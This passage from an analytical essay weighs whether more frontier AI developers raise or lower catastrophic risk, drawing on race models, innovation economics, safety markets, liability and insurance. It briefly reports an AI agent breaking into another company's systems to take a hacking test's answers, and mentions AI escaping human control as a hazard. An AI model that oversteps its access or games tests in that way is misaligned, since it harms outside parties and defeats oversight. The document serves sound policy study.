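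The middle row of the table is thus an input, and the model produces only the differences between the rows. The 5 percent safety share is also an assumption. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares it with Anthropic's report that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026. Safety's share of Anthropic's total computing was smaller, since the company also uses computing to serve customers.

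The value of a head start can change the result as much as the number of developers. With three developers, if a head start is half as valuable, the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent, slightly lower than with two developers and a head start of the original value. If a head start is twice as valuable, the chance rises to 81 percent, the same as with a fourth developer. In Gan's model, an authority that blocked a merger to keep three competitors, and also made it easier for customers to switch to an AI system released later, might therefore leave the industry safer than if it had allowed the merger. This depends on whether easier switching makes a head start less valuable, because Gan does not model customers switching.

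The results also depend on the assumed level of danger and the length of the period. When Gan repeats the calculation for three developers with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the value of a month at the same research share is only 1.7 percent, and κ has to be much lower for developers to choose that share. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces that share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone make developers spend more than half of their computing power on research. The calibration also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 for a 12-month period, three developers spend the maximum 95 percent on research.

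### What happens when everyone must spend more on safety

When every developer has to raise its safety share to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent, partly because developers respond by racing faster, raising research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power and leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46 percent by Gan's formulas if research had stayed at 50 percent, so the extra research cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction. Raising the safety share to 10 percent instead increases research to 59 percent and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 67.5 percent.

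Developers speed up because safety work has left less danger for a delay to remove. At the old pace, *V* is now below the hurdle, so a developer no longer gains enough from another month of delay to justify waiting. Developers spend more on research until *V* reaches the hurdle again or they run out of computing power.

More productive safety research has a similar effect. With 25 percent more knowledge from each month of safety work, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept their original speed. But they raise research to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. For larger improvements, this response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Total risk still falls in Gan's results, unlike in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's example, where both sides deploy a safer technology more often.

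A minimum safety share therefore has less effect when developers can meet it by diverting computing power from their customers. The AI Futures Project proposes limiting this by combining a 25 percent minimum for safety with a 70 percent minimum for serving outside customers, which would leave only 5 percent for capability research. Gan's experiment imposes only the safety minimum.

### If every developer brings its own danger

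All the results in the table assume that an extra developer adds no danger unless the industry speeds up. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives. The assumption is hard to defend for some dangers, such as an AI system escaping human control. If that could happen at any company training such systems, an extra company would add another place where it could happen, even if nobody worked faster.

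Gan therefore also solves the model with a fixed hazard per developer, equal to a third of the total in the three-developer case. A new rival then does not reduce the part of the danger that each developer counts. The condition for accepting a month's delay becomes

*V* ≥ 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π.

With the same prize and contest as before, the hurdle is 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 percent for three, 8.0 percent for four and 7.5 percent for five. Past three developers, each can therefore choose a lower research share as rivals enter. A developer in a crowded race has a small chance of the prize, so the ordinary business it would have kept anyway makes up more of what it could lose in a catastrophe. In the formula, π falls from 60 percent with two developers to 37.5 percent with five.

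Slower developers do not make the industry safer here. Each developer faces the same hurdle whether there are two or five, so each would spend the same share on research. But five developers create two and a half times as much cumulative hazard. Total risk rises with each addition from one developer to five, although this need not hold for every choice of inputs to the model.

This result makes the race view harder to test by looking at a single company. A developer could slow down and appear more careful after a rival enters, even as the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the industry rises.

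### Where the models agree and what remains unmeasured

In the models by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and by Gan, adding developers tends to make the industry more dangerous. Companies in both models can understand the danger perfectly and still create too much of it, because being first is valuable and others bear part of the harm. The models differ on how each company responds as the number of companies grows. Each shifts toward speed when companies share a fixed pool of resources, but may slow down when companies have separate resources and the hazard per developer is fixed.

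The two assumptions also fit different events. When two developers merge, they combine staff and computing power that already exist, so a fixed pool of resources is the better starting point. When a company like Meta enters with tens of billions of dollars from its other businesses, it adds resources that would not otherwise have gone into frontier AI, as in Gan's model. Most real cases are a mixture, since even a rich entrant has to compete for a limited supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers.

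A third model supports a narrower version of the shared conclusion. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. A catastrophe becomes more likely as the more advanced firm goes further. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the pair takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a definite limit. The finding that they go at least as far as a monopolist assumes that a rival's progress never makes a firm's own further progress proportionally less valuable, so it may not hold where a strong rival discourages a firm from investing.

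The models leave out much of how developers make decisions over time. Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide their resources once, and developers in Gan's keep the same research share for the whole period. A real company could slow down after a frightening test result or speed up after learning that a rival was close. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can react in this way, but the model has only two, so it cannot show what a third would change.

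Neither Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues nor Gan measured how real developers changed their spending on speed or safety when a rival entered. They also did not estimate how much a month's lead is worth, or how much of an entrant's computing power would otherwise have gone to existing developers. Researchers could learn something about these quantities from sales after model releases and companies' chip contracts. They have no comparable record for estimating *V*, the reduction in catastrophic danger from another month of delay.

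## The argument that competition drives innovation, including in safety

In most race models, safety takes a developer time or resources, so pressure to get ahead discourages it. The innovation view starts from an older question in economics, whether competition makes companies invest more or less in improving their products. If it makes them invest more, and a safer AI model is a better product, competition should increase investment in safety too.

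### Schumpeter, Arrow and a confusing name

Economists call a family of models of innovation and growth "Schumpeterian", but Joseph Schumpeter himself doubted that fierce competition was good for innovation. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021), a survey of this research, summarises the argument he made in the 1940s. He argued that a company will pay for research only if success brings unusually high profits for a while, and that rivals remove those profits if they copy the invention at once. He also thought that competition left companies with less money for research.

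In 1962, Kenneth Arrow showed why a monopolist might innovate less than a company facing competition. Suppose an invention would earn its owner a profit of 10 a year. A monopolist that already earns 6 gains only 4, because the new profit replaces the old one, which economists call the replacement effect. A company in a competitive industry, which earns nothing beyond its costs, gains the full 10.

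Arrow's result assumes that the monopolist is secure from new competitors. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist may innovate to keep a newcomer out. Suppose the monopolist earns 10, and each company would earn 3 if the newcomer invented something first. The newcomer would gain 3 by inventing it first, while the monopolist would avoid losing 7 by doing so. Arrow also analysed only cheaper ways of making an existing product, and *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that his result can reverse for new products. In one of its models, a monopolist gains more from a new product than a newcomer does if, and only if, the new product is better than the old one. Most new frontier models are better products, so Arrow's argument alone does not show that competition speeds up their development.

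Later Schumpeterian models include both Arrow's argument that competition encourages innovation and Schumpeter's argument that it discourages innovation. In the best known of these models, the "Schumpeterian effect" refers only to the discouraging effect. Someone who calls the view that competition drives innovation "Schumpeterian" may therefore be relying on the opposite of what Schumpeter argued.

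### Why the effect can change direction

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries with two firms that improve their technology one step at a time. The firms are never more than one step apart, because whenever the leader advances, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. The leader therefore can't widen its lead and has no reason to innovate.

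Suppose a leader earns 10 a year and a laggard earns 0. Level firms earn 10(1 − *d*) each, where *d* measures how hard they compete. If they collude fully, they split the leader's profit and earn 5 each, so *d* is 0.5. If they undercut each other until neither makes a profit, *d* is 1.

If a firm that is level with its rival innovates, it becomes the leader and its yearly profit rises by 10*d*. If a laggard innovates, it draws level and its profit rises by 10(1 − *d*). These gains are 6 and 4 when *d* is 0.6, and 9 and 1 when *d* is 0.9. Stiffer competition, meaning a higher *d*, therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate because staying level has become less profitable, which is known as the escape-competition effect. Laggards have less reason to innovate because drawing level now earns them little.

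The overall result depends on how much time firms spend level with each other, which competition also changes. When competition is stiff, one firm soon pulls ahead and the discouraged laggard takes longer to catch up, so the industry spends more of its time with one firm behind.

A numerical example shows how an inverted U can follow. Suppose that a firm pays 10*n*² a year to innovate at an average rate of *n* steps a year, and that a laggard gets an extra 0.3 steps a year free by copying. If firms do not discount future profits, the formulas of Aghion and colleagues give these results:

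| Competition *d* | Level firm's gain in yearly profit | Laggard's gain in yearly profit | Share of time the firms are level | Steps per year, both firms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 34% | 0.804 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 29% | 0.798 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 27% | 0.790 |

Innovation peaks when *d* is about 0.73 and the firms are level a third of the time. Laggards keep investing even when *d* is 1, because drawing level gives them a chance to take the lead later.

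In this example, innovation rises and falls by only about 2 percent, and the pattern depends on how easily laggards can copy. If copying alone moved them forward 0.1 steps a year, more competition would always slow innovation, while at 0.5 steps it would always speed up innovation because the firms would be level more often. Rivals in frontier AI often catch up within months, so on this theory competition is more likely to encourage innovation there than in an industry with an entrenched leader. The race view's warning about narrow leads applies to the same situation.

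### What the data show

Aghion and colleagues tested their model on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by subtracting the industry's average profit margin from 1, so a 5 percent margin gives a score of 0.95.

The fitted curve rises to a peak at about 0.95 and then falls. Its coefficients imply that an industry with a 10 percent margin produces about 36 percent fewer patents than at the peak, and one with a 2 percent margin about 20 percent fewer.

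Innovation can also affect competition, since a successful inventor may earn higher margins. The economists therefore used changes in competition that came from privatisations, the European single market and British monopoly investigations, which had little obvious connection to innovation, and the curve kept its shape. As the model predicts, more competitive industries also had wider technology gaps, and the curve was steeper where companies were close together. Measuring innovation by research spending instead of patents gave a similar curve, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

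The falling half of the curve has attracted the most doubt. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) that the plotted data look more like a curve that flattens out. The original paper had fitted a quadratic, which cannot rise and then level off. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), Gelman fitted a curve that can, and still found a probability of over 99 percent that innovation rises and then falls. But this result requires all 17 industries to share a curve of the same shape. He also remained unsure whether patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition.

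Studies of other countries have had mixed results. Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013) used American manufacturing data and found that more competition was associated with slightly less innovation. This may be because American companies were further apart technologically than British ones, though the samples also differed. A Spanish study found a positive relationship. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that the average relationship is more positive than negative.

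The same survey describes two studies of American antitrust enforcement. One found that innovation rose substantially after the government broke up the telephone company AT&T. The other found that members of prosecuted cartels innovated more while the cartels were operating, apparently because they had more money for research. The second result supports Schumpeter's concern about funding, which matters for safety work if a developer pays for it out of profits.

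### Intel without AMD

The 2005 model always has two firms and varies only how hard they compete, so it cannot show what adding or removing a firm would do. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied that question for Intel and AMD, which together made 95 percent of personal computer processors. They built a model in which the companies choose prices and research spending while customers decide when to upgrade, fitted it to data from 1993 to 2004, and then removed AMD from the model.

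Without competition from AMD, Intel's processors would have improved 4.2 percent faster, but consumers would have lost about $12 billion a year because prices would have been 50 percent higher. Intel also had to compete with processors it had already sold, since 82 percent of computer purchases in 2004 replaced an older machine. Without AMD, it could have charged more for each upgrade, so it would have had more to gain from giving customers a reason to buy one.

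The model's result reverses, so that competition speeds up innovation, if enough customers are buying for the first time or if customers care much more about quality and less about price. When Goettler and Gordon cut the laggard's catch-up advantage to 40 percent of its estimated size, two equal companies also innovated 11 percent faster than a monopolist. When they removed the advantage entirely, the laggard eventually gave up and innovation fell sharply.

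Later events also fit less well with the estimate. According to the technology site Digital Trends, AMD fell far behind in the early 2010s, and Intel then sold several generations of processors with the same number of cores and only slightly better performance. Intel fully responded only after years of strong competition from AMD. This is a single episode, and technical trouble may explain part of the slowdown, since Intel used one manufacturing process for much of the period.

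A developer that sells AI by subscription competes less with its own past sales than Intel did, because customers who stop paying lose access to the model. The main reason for Intel's faster progress as a monopolist is therefore weaker in AI, except where customers can keep using a downloaded open-weight model.

### Safety work that also makes models more useful

None of these studies measured safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) points out that a technology race can also involve a trade-off between speed and reducing risk. Applying innovation economics to safety therefore requires explaining why companies under pressure would make advances in safety as well as in other areas.

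The simplest reason to think competition drives innovation in safety is that some safety research improves the product. Training a model to do what its user intends makes it easier to control and to sell. A model that asks before deleting files, or says when it does not know an answer, is safer and more valuable to a business. A developer level with its rivals could use such research to get ahead.

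Suppose a method of this kind raises a level firm's chance of taking the lead this year by 10 percentage points. In the two-firm example, taking the lead is worth 10*d*, so the method is worth a tenth of that. Its value rises from 0.5 when *d* is 0.5 to 0.9 when *d* is 0.9, so stiffer competition nearly doubles the incentive to develop it.

Suppose a test for dangerous abilities takes researchers away from the next model and lowers the firm's chance of taking the lead by 10 percentage points. The test costs the firm 0.5 when *d* is 0.5 and 0.9 when *d* is 0.9, so the stronger competition nearly doubles the incentive to skip it. A precaution that affects neither the firm's profit nor its position is worth nothing to the firm at any level of competition.

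The argument that competition drives safety innovation depends on safety advances bringing developers profit or a better competitive position. The original race model assumes instead that every precaution sets a developer back in the race. Both can be true of the same company, which may respond to a close rival by making its coding assistant more reliable while spending less time testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

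Even when safety work helps a company compete, competition may not change the share of its resources that goes to safety. If an ordinary capability advance would raise the firm's chance of leading by 20 points, it is worth twice as much as the safety method whether *d* is 0.5 or 0.9. A developer that can raise more money may spend more on both, but one with a fixed number of researchers has no new reason to move them to safety. A trailing developer may lose interest in both, since catching up with the leader is worth less to it when competition is stiff.

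Useful safety methods can also speed up the industry. If a method makes each new model 20 percent less likely to cause a catastrophe but leads developers to release 30 percent more models, the total risk rises by about 4 percent. The effect is milder in Gan's model, where developers respond to better safety research by speeding up, but lose only part of its benefit. An AI model that follows instructions more reliably may also do so for someone planning an attack.

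### The value of trying different approaches

Nobody knows yet which methods will keep much more capable AI systems under control, so trying several is especially valuable at this stage. If one approach has a 20 percent chance of working, five independent approaches with the same chance give a 67 percent chance that at least one works. A single developer could try all five, but with separate companies, one management team's mistaken judgement is less likely to end a promising line of research.

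Developers hire from the same group of researchers, read the same papers and build similar models, so one wrong assumption could make all their approaches to safety fail. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of such a flaw, and each approach has a 40 percent chance of working if there is none. Each approach then has a 20 percent chance overall, and the chance that at least one of five works is 46 percent, compared with 67 percent if the five were independent.

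Splitting the same resources among more companies can remove most of the remaining benefit of variety. If smaller budgets cut each of five independent approaches to a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is only 23 percent. The argument for variety is therefore stronger when a new company brings its own money and ideas than when it hires away an existing safety team.

A successful safety method also has to spread, because if one of five developers keeps it secret, the other four remain as dangerous as before. Faster copying helps the public but reduces the inventor's reward, as Schumpeter feared. Companies lose the least by giving away methods that bring no commercial advantage, but they also have the least commercial reason to develop them.

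### Rivals who expose each other's failures

Competing companies have a reason to publicise faults in each other's models that the developers themselves have little reason to disclose. In the two-firm example, a level firm that demonstrates a dangerous fault in its rival's model, and so drives away the rival's customers, becomes the leader and gains 10*d*. Stiffer competition makes it more worthwhile to look for such faults, and the prospect of exposure gives each company a reason to fix its own first. A monopolist would face scrutiny only from people outside the industry, such as academics and regulators, who usually have less computing power and fewer specialists.

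Competitors can push a developer to improve safety by exposing faults in its models, but only if they can find a fault and demonstrate it convincingly, and customers care about it. A company cannot test a model that another developer uses only internally. It also gains little by exposing a fault that its own model shares, so if the same trick gets past every developer's safeguards, each may prefer to keep quiet about it.

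The most dangerous faults in a model are the hardest to publicise responsibly. A public demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen might show a terrorist how to do it. A careful rival would report the problem privately, which could make the model safer but would not win the rival any customers.

### Where safety wins profit and where it does not

Product safety is the kind of safety most likely to bring in sales, but competition can also reduce the money available for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider of AI technology and several firms that compete to sell products based on it. Competing on safety leads the firms to invest more in it, but stiffer competition also lowers their profits, which leaves them less to invest. Total safety investment can therefore rise or fall as competition increases. Subscription fees raise both the provider's profit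 and safety investment. The provider's own safety work benefits every firm that uses its technology, so the return on that work grows with the number of firms. This gives a frontier developer a reason to invest in safety as more businesses build on its model, whether or not it faces more rivals.

Precautions against catastrophe are much harder to sell. If a precaution lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 2 to 1 percent, users will probably notice no difference in the product. Even customers who understand the danger cannot protect themselves by choosing a careful supplier. If five developers each account for a fifth of the total danger and one halves its share, the total falls by a tenth for everyone, including the other four's customers. Customers can therefore let others pay for that protection, and the careful developer may have higher costs without any extra sales.

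## When customers pay for safety and when nobody does

The race view and the innovation view differ mainly over who pays for a precaution. Competition rewards safety when buyers can tell how safe a product is and can switch sellers, and when the harm would fall on them or on someone who can sue.

Many ordinary products meet all three conditions. AI models meet them for some harms and fail them for others.

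### What makes safety sell

Askell and colleagues set out the standard argument. If buyers know how safe each product is, they pay less for a risky one or go elsewhere, and its maker's reputation also suffers. AI buyers seldom know how safe a product is, partly because a neural network's decisions are hard to explain. A developer may also misjudge the safety of its own model and then invest less in safety than its customers would want.

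Some precautions are very hard for outsiders to detect. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data, but they usually disclose little about those data. A customer choosing between two models therefore cannot easily find out which developer filtered its data.

Even well-informed buyers pay mainly for their own protection. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars that might have had faulty brakes. Drivers want good brakes for their own safety, and pedestrians benefit too. Paying users get no such benefit from a model that refuses to help with a pathogen. Customers for facial recognition may even want to use it for harm, such as tracking political opponents. Microsoft called for regulation that would require every company to invest in reducing such risks.

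The effect of easier switching depends on whether buyers can judge safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews economic models in which companies take too little care when their products are poor substitutes, because customers have nowhere else to go. When the products are close substitutes, companies compete for customers by improving safety, and may even spend more on it than it is worth. But if buyers cannot judge safety, they will switch for a lower price or a more capable model, and a developer that spends money or time on hidden precautions will lose them.

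### Ordinary errors in a competitive market

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy of INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, models a provider and the competing firms that use its technology. For example, several travel agencies might use the same language model to run their customer service chatbots. The chatbots lower the agencies' costs but sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which can damage an agency's reputation or lead to a fine.

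The provider first decides how much safety data to train the model on. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and competes with the other agencies for customers. An agency's cost of serving one customer, before the fee, is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *k* is the agency's safety data and *n* is the provider's. The cost with perfect training would be *a*, and *b* measures how expensive errors are. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data are less useful to an agency than its own. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data are added. If β is 1, doubling the effective data (the amount in brackets) halves the cost of accidents.

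Tsoy finds that competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The sales it takes add to its own profit but not to the industry's. Suppose two agencies offer very similar services, at 0.9 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If β is 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each ends up with about 35 percent more effective data than would maximise their joint profit. This may still be too little for the public, since the industry's profit leaves out any harm to customers that the companies do not pay for.

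Stiffer competition lowers profits, which has the opposite effect. In the same example, each agency's effective data fall by 8 percent as the two services go from unrelated to two-thirds similar, then recover slightly as the services become almost identical. With five agencies, the fall is 26 percent.

Adding agencies also has a mixed effect. If the services are half similar, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's effective data by 17 percent. But the provider invests more when there are more agencies. With enough of them, it does all the safety training itself, and adding more agencies then makes the chatbots safer.

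The provider may still invest too little in safety, because it pays for the work before bargaining over fees and then receives only part of what the work is worth to the agencies. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but each bargains alone. While they are still adding their own data, they make up the shortfall, so it mostly wastes money. If they have stopped adding data, the shortfall can leave the chatbots less safe.

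Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers, which is closer to the question of how many frontier developers there should be, and concludes that competition would lower fees and leave safety investment unchanged as long as switching providers is costly. Without switching costs, providers would cut prices until none earned anything. The sketch does not account for each provider serving fewer agencies. If two providers divided the agencies equally and did all the safety training, each agency would have about a fifth less effective data than with a single provider, according to Tsoy's formulas with β at 1 and ρ at 0.5.

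The model covers ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and Tsoy excludes catastrophes. It therefore supports part of the innovation view when the harm is bad advice from a chatbot, but it is not evidence that competition would make developers stop an AI system from helping someone build a weapon.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

Reputation can protect buyers who discover a fault only after they have paid. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, found that reputation can keep a seller honest without the courts only if the seller earns a profit margin on future sales that it would lose by cheating.

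Suppose a careful version of a product costs 10 to make and a careless version costs 6, and buyers cannot tell them apart until they have used them. If competition drives the price down to 10, an honest company makes no profit, so it has no future profit to lose by cheating. It can gain 4 on each sale by selling the careless version for a year, even if every customer then finds out and leaves. Buyers who expect this will pay only 6, so nobody makes the careful version.

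A price of 10.20 would solve the problem if the interest rate is 5 percent and a cheating company cannot increase its sales. A margin of 0.20 a year forever is worth 4 today, as much as the company could gain by cheating.

The required margin rises steeply if cheating is hard to detect. The margin has to be 2 if careless work has a 10 percent chance of coming to light each year, and 20 if the chance is 1 percent. At a margin of 20, the product must sell for three times what it costs to make. Skipped precautions against rare catastrophes are hard to detect, because a developer could skip them for decades before anything went wrong.

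Competition does not necessarily destroy the margin. In Klein and Leffler's model, new companies cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers know that anyone selling below the quality-assuring price will cheat on quality. The newcomers instead spend on things that would lose their value if customers left, such as a brand. This spending uses up the extra profit but still gives them a reason not to cheat.

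That only works if buyers know roughly what quality costs. Few customers know what it costs to make a frontier model adequately safe, so a developer that cuts its safety work and its prices may look more efficient. Its careful rivals must then accept lower margins or lose sales. Studies that Trout reviews also find that reputation becomes less effective as the number of companies grows or their products become more alike.

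Developers do have other investments at stake. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a developer might recover little of that if its customers left. Its chips give it less reason to be honest, because it could rent them to someone else.

The prospect of a decisive breakthrough further weakens the incentive to protect a reputation. Klein and Leffler point out that no profit margin will keep a company honest if everyone knows which sales will be its last. A developer has a similar reason to neglect its reputation if it expects a breakthrough to make its present business unimportant, or if it is about to run out of money.

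Repeat customers give companies one reason to maintain quality. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* describes how companies may also maintain it if some buyers can judge it in advance, if buyers sometimes spot flaws, or if the law punishes fraud. Large businesses that test models before buying them, and the independent ratings now on the market, can encourage product safety in this way, but can do much less for catastrophic safety.

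### A precaution that protects everyone

Some precautions would benefit the whole industry, but no single company has enough reason to pay for them. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because such a disaster could ruin every developer's reputation.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and averts an expected loss of 3 that all developers would share equally. A lone developer would bear the whole loss, so it buys the precaution and comes out 2 ahead. With four developers, each would save only 0.75 by paying 1 for the precaution, so none buys it. If all four bought such a precaution, each would pay 1 and avoid four losses of 0.75, or 3 in total, and come out 2 ahead. This is the same problem as the hazard externality in the race models.

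Customers can change the decision by covering only part of the cost. If the precaution also made the product more reliable and brought in an extra profit of 0.30, each of the four developers would gain 1.05 for a cost of 1, and so would buy it.

A monopoly does not solve the whole problem either. If the same precaution also prevented a loss of 30 to the public, it would be worth buying at any cost up to 33, but a monopolist interested only in profit would pay no more than 3.

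Safety research costs a developer about the same however many customers it has. Suppose a $100 million project would make a model worth $1 more to each user. A developer with 200 million users could earn $200 million from it. If four developers each had 50 million users, none could earn more than $50 million, so none would do the research alone. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to use the results without paying.

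Bengio and colleagues list such market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risk. They note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence yet about how well these work over time.

These calculations assume that developers care only about profit. Askell and colleagues call this a kind of worst case, because the people who run, fund and work for AI companies also care about the harm they might do. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them behave that way.

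### Making developers pay for harm

If the developer responsible for an accident had to pay for all of the damage, a loss of 3 in the example, it would buy the precaution no matter how many rivals it had. Liability can therefore lead developers to buy precautions that customers cannot see and would not pay for.

Courts have begun to apply existing law to AI. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers for themselves. Google's size may make it easy to sue, but a false summary also has an identifiable publisher, which many AI harms lack.

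In a more serious case that summer, the victim was not acting as the developer's customer. An OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to a hacking test. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Porcaro argues that American courts should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity.

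Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone the animal hurts. A victim would not have to prove which precaution the developer should have taken, which helps when outsiders cannot see how the developer works. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, a bipartisan group of US senators has gone further and proposed civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them.

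Even under strict liability, an injured party must prove who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility may be divided among the developer, the company that built an application, the business that deployed it and the user. Tracing the cause is harder when AI agents act with little human oversight.

Changing who pays may also have no effect on safety. Tsoy finds that if a law only moves part of the travel agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees, but safety investment stays the same. Liability for harm that neither side previously paid for can raise investment if safety work can prevent much of that harm. Otherwise, the added cost mainly lowers profits, which can reduce investment.

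A company also cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and removes a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. It averts an expected loss of $10 billion, so it is worth taking. But if the developer has $100 billion in assets, an accident can cost it only that much. The precaution then saves the developer an expected $1 billion, so the developer has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on it. Trout finds little evidence of this problem among the largest developers for losses that private insurers could cover, so the problem matters mainly for smaller companies and the largest disasters.

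Kahn adds that strict liability might curtail open-source AI. Someone who publishes an open-weight model cannot withdraw every copy or monitor how people use it. Kahn also warns that liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself.

In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports holding AI companies liable but rejects the argument that liability is an alternative to regulation, because he thinks it will not work without suitable regulation. Compensation may also come too late to help after a catastrophe, whereas regulation can require precautions beforehand.

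### What insurance can add

Insurance can turn a rare future loss into a yearly bill for a developer. If an insurer can verify that the precaution in the earlier example lowers the expected damage by 3, it can reduce the premium by about that amount, and the developer saves money straight away. That saving may influence managers who would otherwise ignore an accident that will probably not happen while they are in charge.

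But an insured developer has less to lose from an accident, which economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. They can inspect the developer's safety work, fund safety research, refuse coverage, or require the developer to pay part of each loss.

Premiums alone would not stop a race because, as Trout explains, a developer whose premium accurately reflects the danger faces much the same choice between safety and speed as it did without insurance. Insurers can change that choice by requiring minimum precautions from all their clients, since they do not mind which client wins. Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that the developers own together.

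An insurer would have to know what to charge. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says that, among other requirements, insurable losses must occur by chance and insurers must be able to estimate their probability and severity. Insurers have little history of frontier AI accidents on which to base those estimates. Deliberate attacks do not happen by chance, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers will struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

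The size of the possible losses also limits what insurance can cover. Trout estimates that private insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and notes that existing policies almost always exclude nuclear and radiological harm, warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and describes much larger catastrophes as nearly uninsurable.

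Governments often pay for disasters that private insurers will not cover. Unless they charge developers for that protection in advance, it works like free insurance and gives the developers less reason to be careful.

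## The view that common rules matter more than the number of rivals

A common rule limits what all developers may do, whereas liability and insurance change what each one pays for the danger it creates. On this view, five rivals can be safe if such a rule binds them, or if each can see that the others have stopped and trusts them not to start again. Two rivals with no rule, no way to see what the other is doing and no trust in each other may be much more dangerous.

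### When rivals can see each other stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms stop development. Each firm keeps earning money from what it has built.

Suppose one firm has stopped development. The other could pull ahead, but at some level of danger continuing is no longer worth it. If another year of development would raise its profit by 30 percent, it stops once the risk of catastrophe reaches about 30 percent a year.

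Suppose both firms are still active when the danger reaches that level. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. Stopping therefore ends the danger without putting either firm behind, so neither goes further. The economists note that the same reasoning works for any number of firms. More rivals can still move the stopping point, because each has more sales to take from the others. In one of their examples, increasing the number of firms from two to five would move it from 3.5 years of development to 4.3. The stopping point may also be far too late for the public, since the firms consider only their own profits.

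Slow detection weakens this result. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices that it has stopped, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is too slow, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until a catastrophe happens. Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh model it as a chance that the rival will never stop, whatever it sees.

In the main numerical example, a catastrophe happens after one year of racing on average. If both firms stop at once, each can expect the equivalent of 10 years of its current profit. If both race forever, each can expect 1.18 years' worth, and a firm that stops while its rival races on forever can expect only 0.74. Because a joint stop is worth so much, two firms that trust each other can get stuck racing only if a stop takes more than 15 years on average to become known.

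Distrust does more damage. Suppose a firm takes two years on average to discover that its rival has stopped. If each firm sees less than a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, both always race. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop together or race forever. Above 17 percent, a firm would rather stop first than join an endless race. At 50 percent, two firms that are both willing to stop will race forever at most 4.4 percent of the time.

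Unless detection is fast enough, speeding it up can make firms race when they might otherwise have stopped, so a slow inspection system can be worse than none. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, they can still stop together when detection takes more than about 2.3 years. When it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race, because each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. They become willing to stop first only when detection takes less than about seven months.

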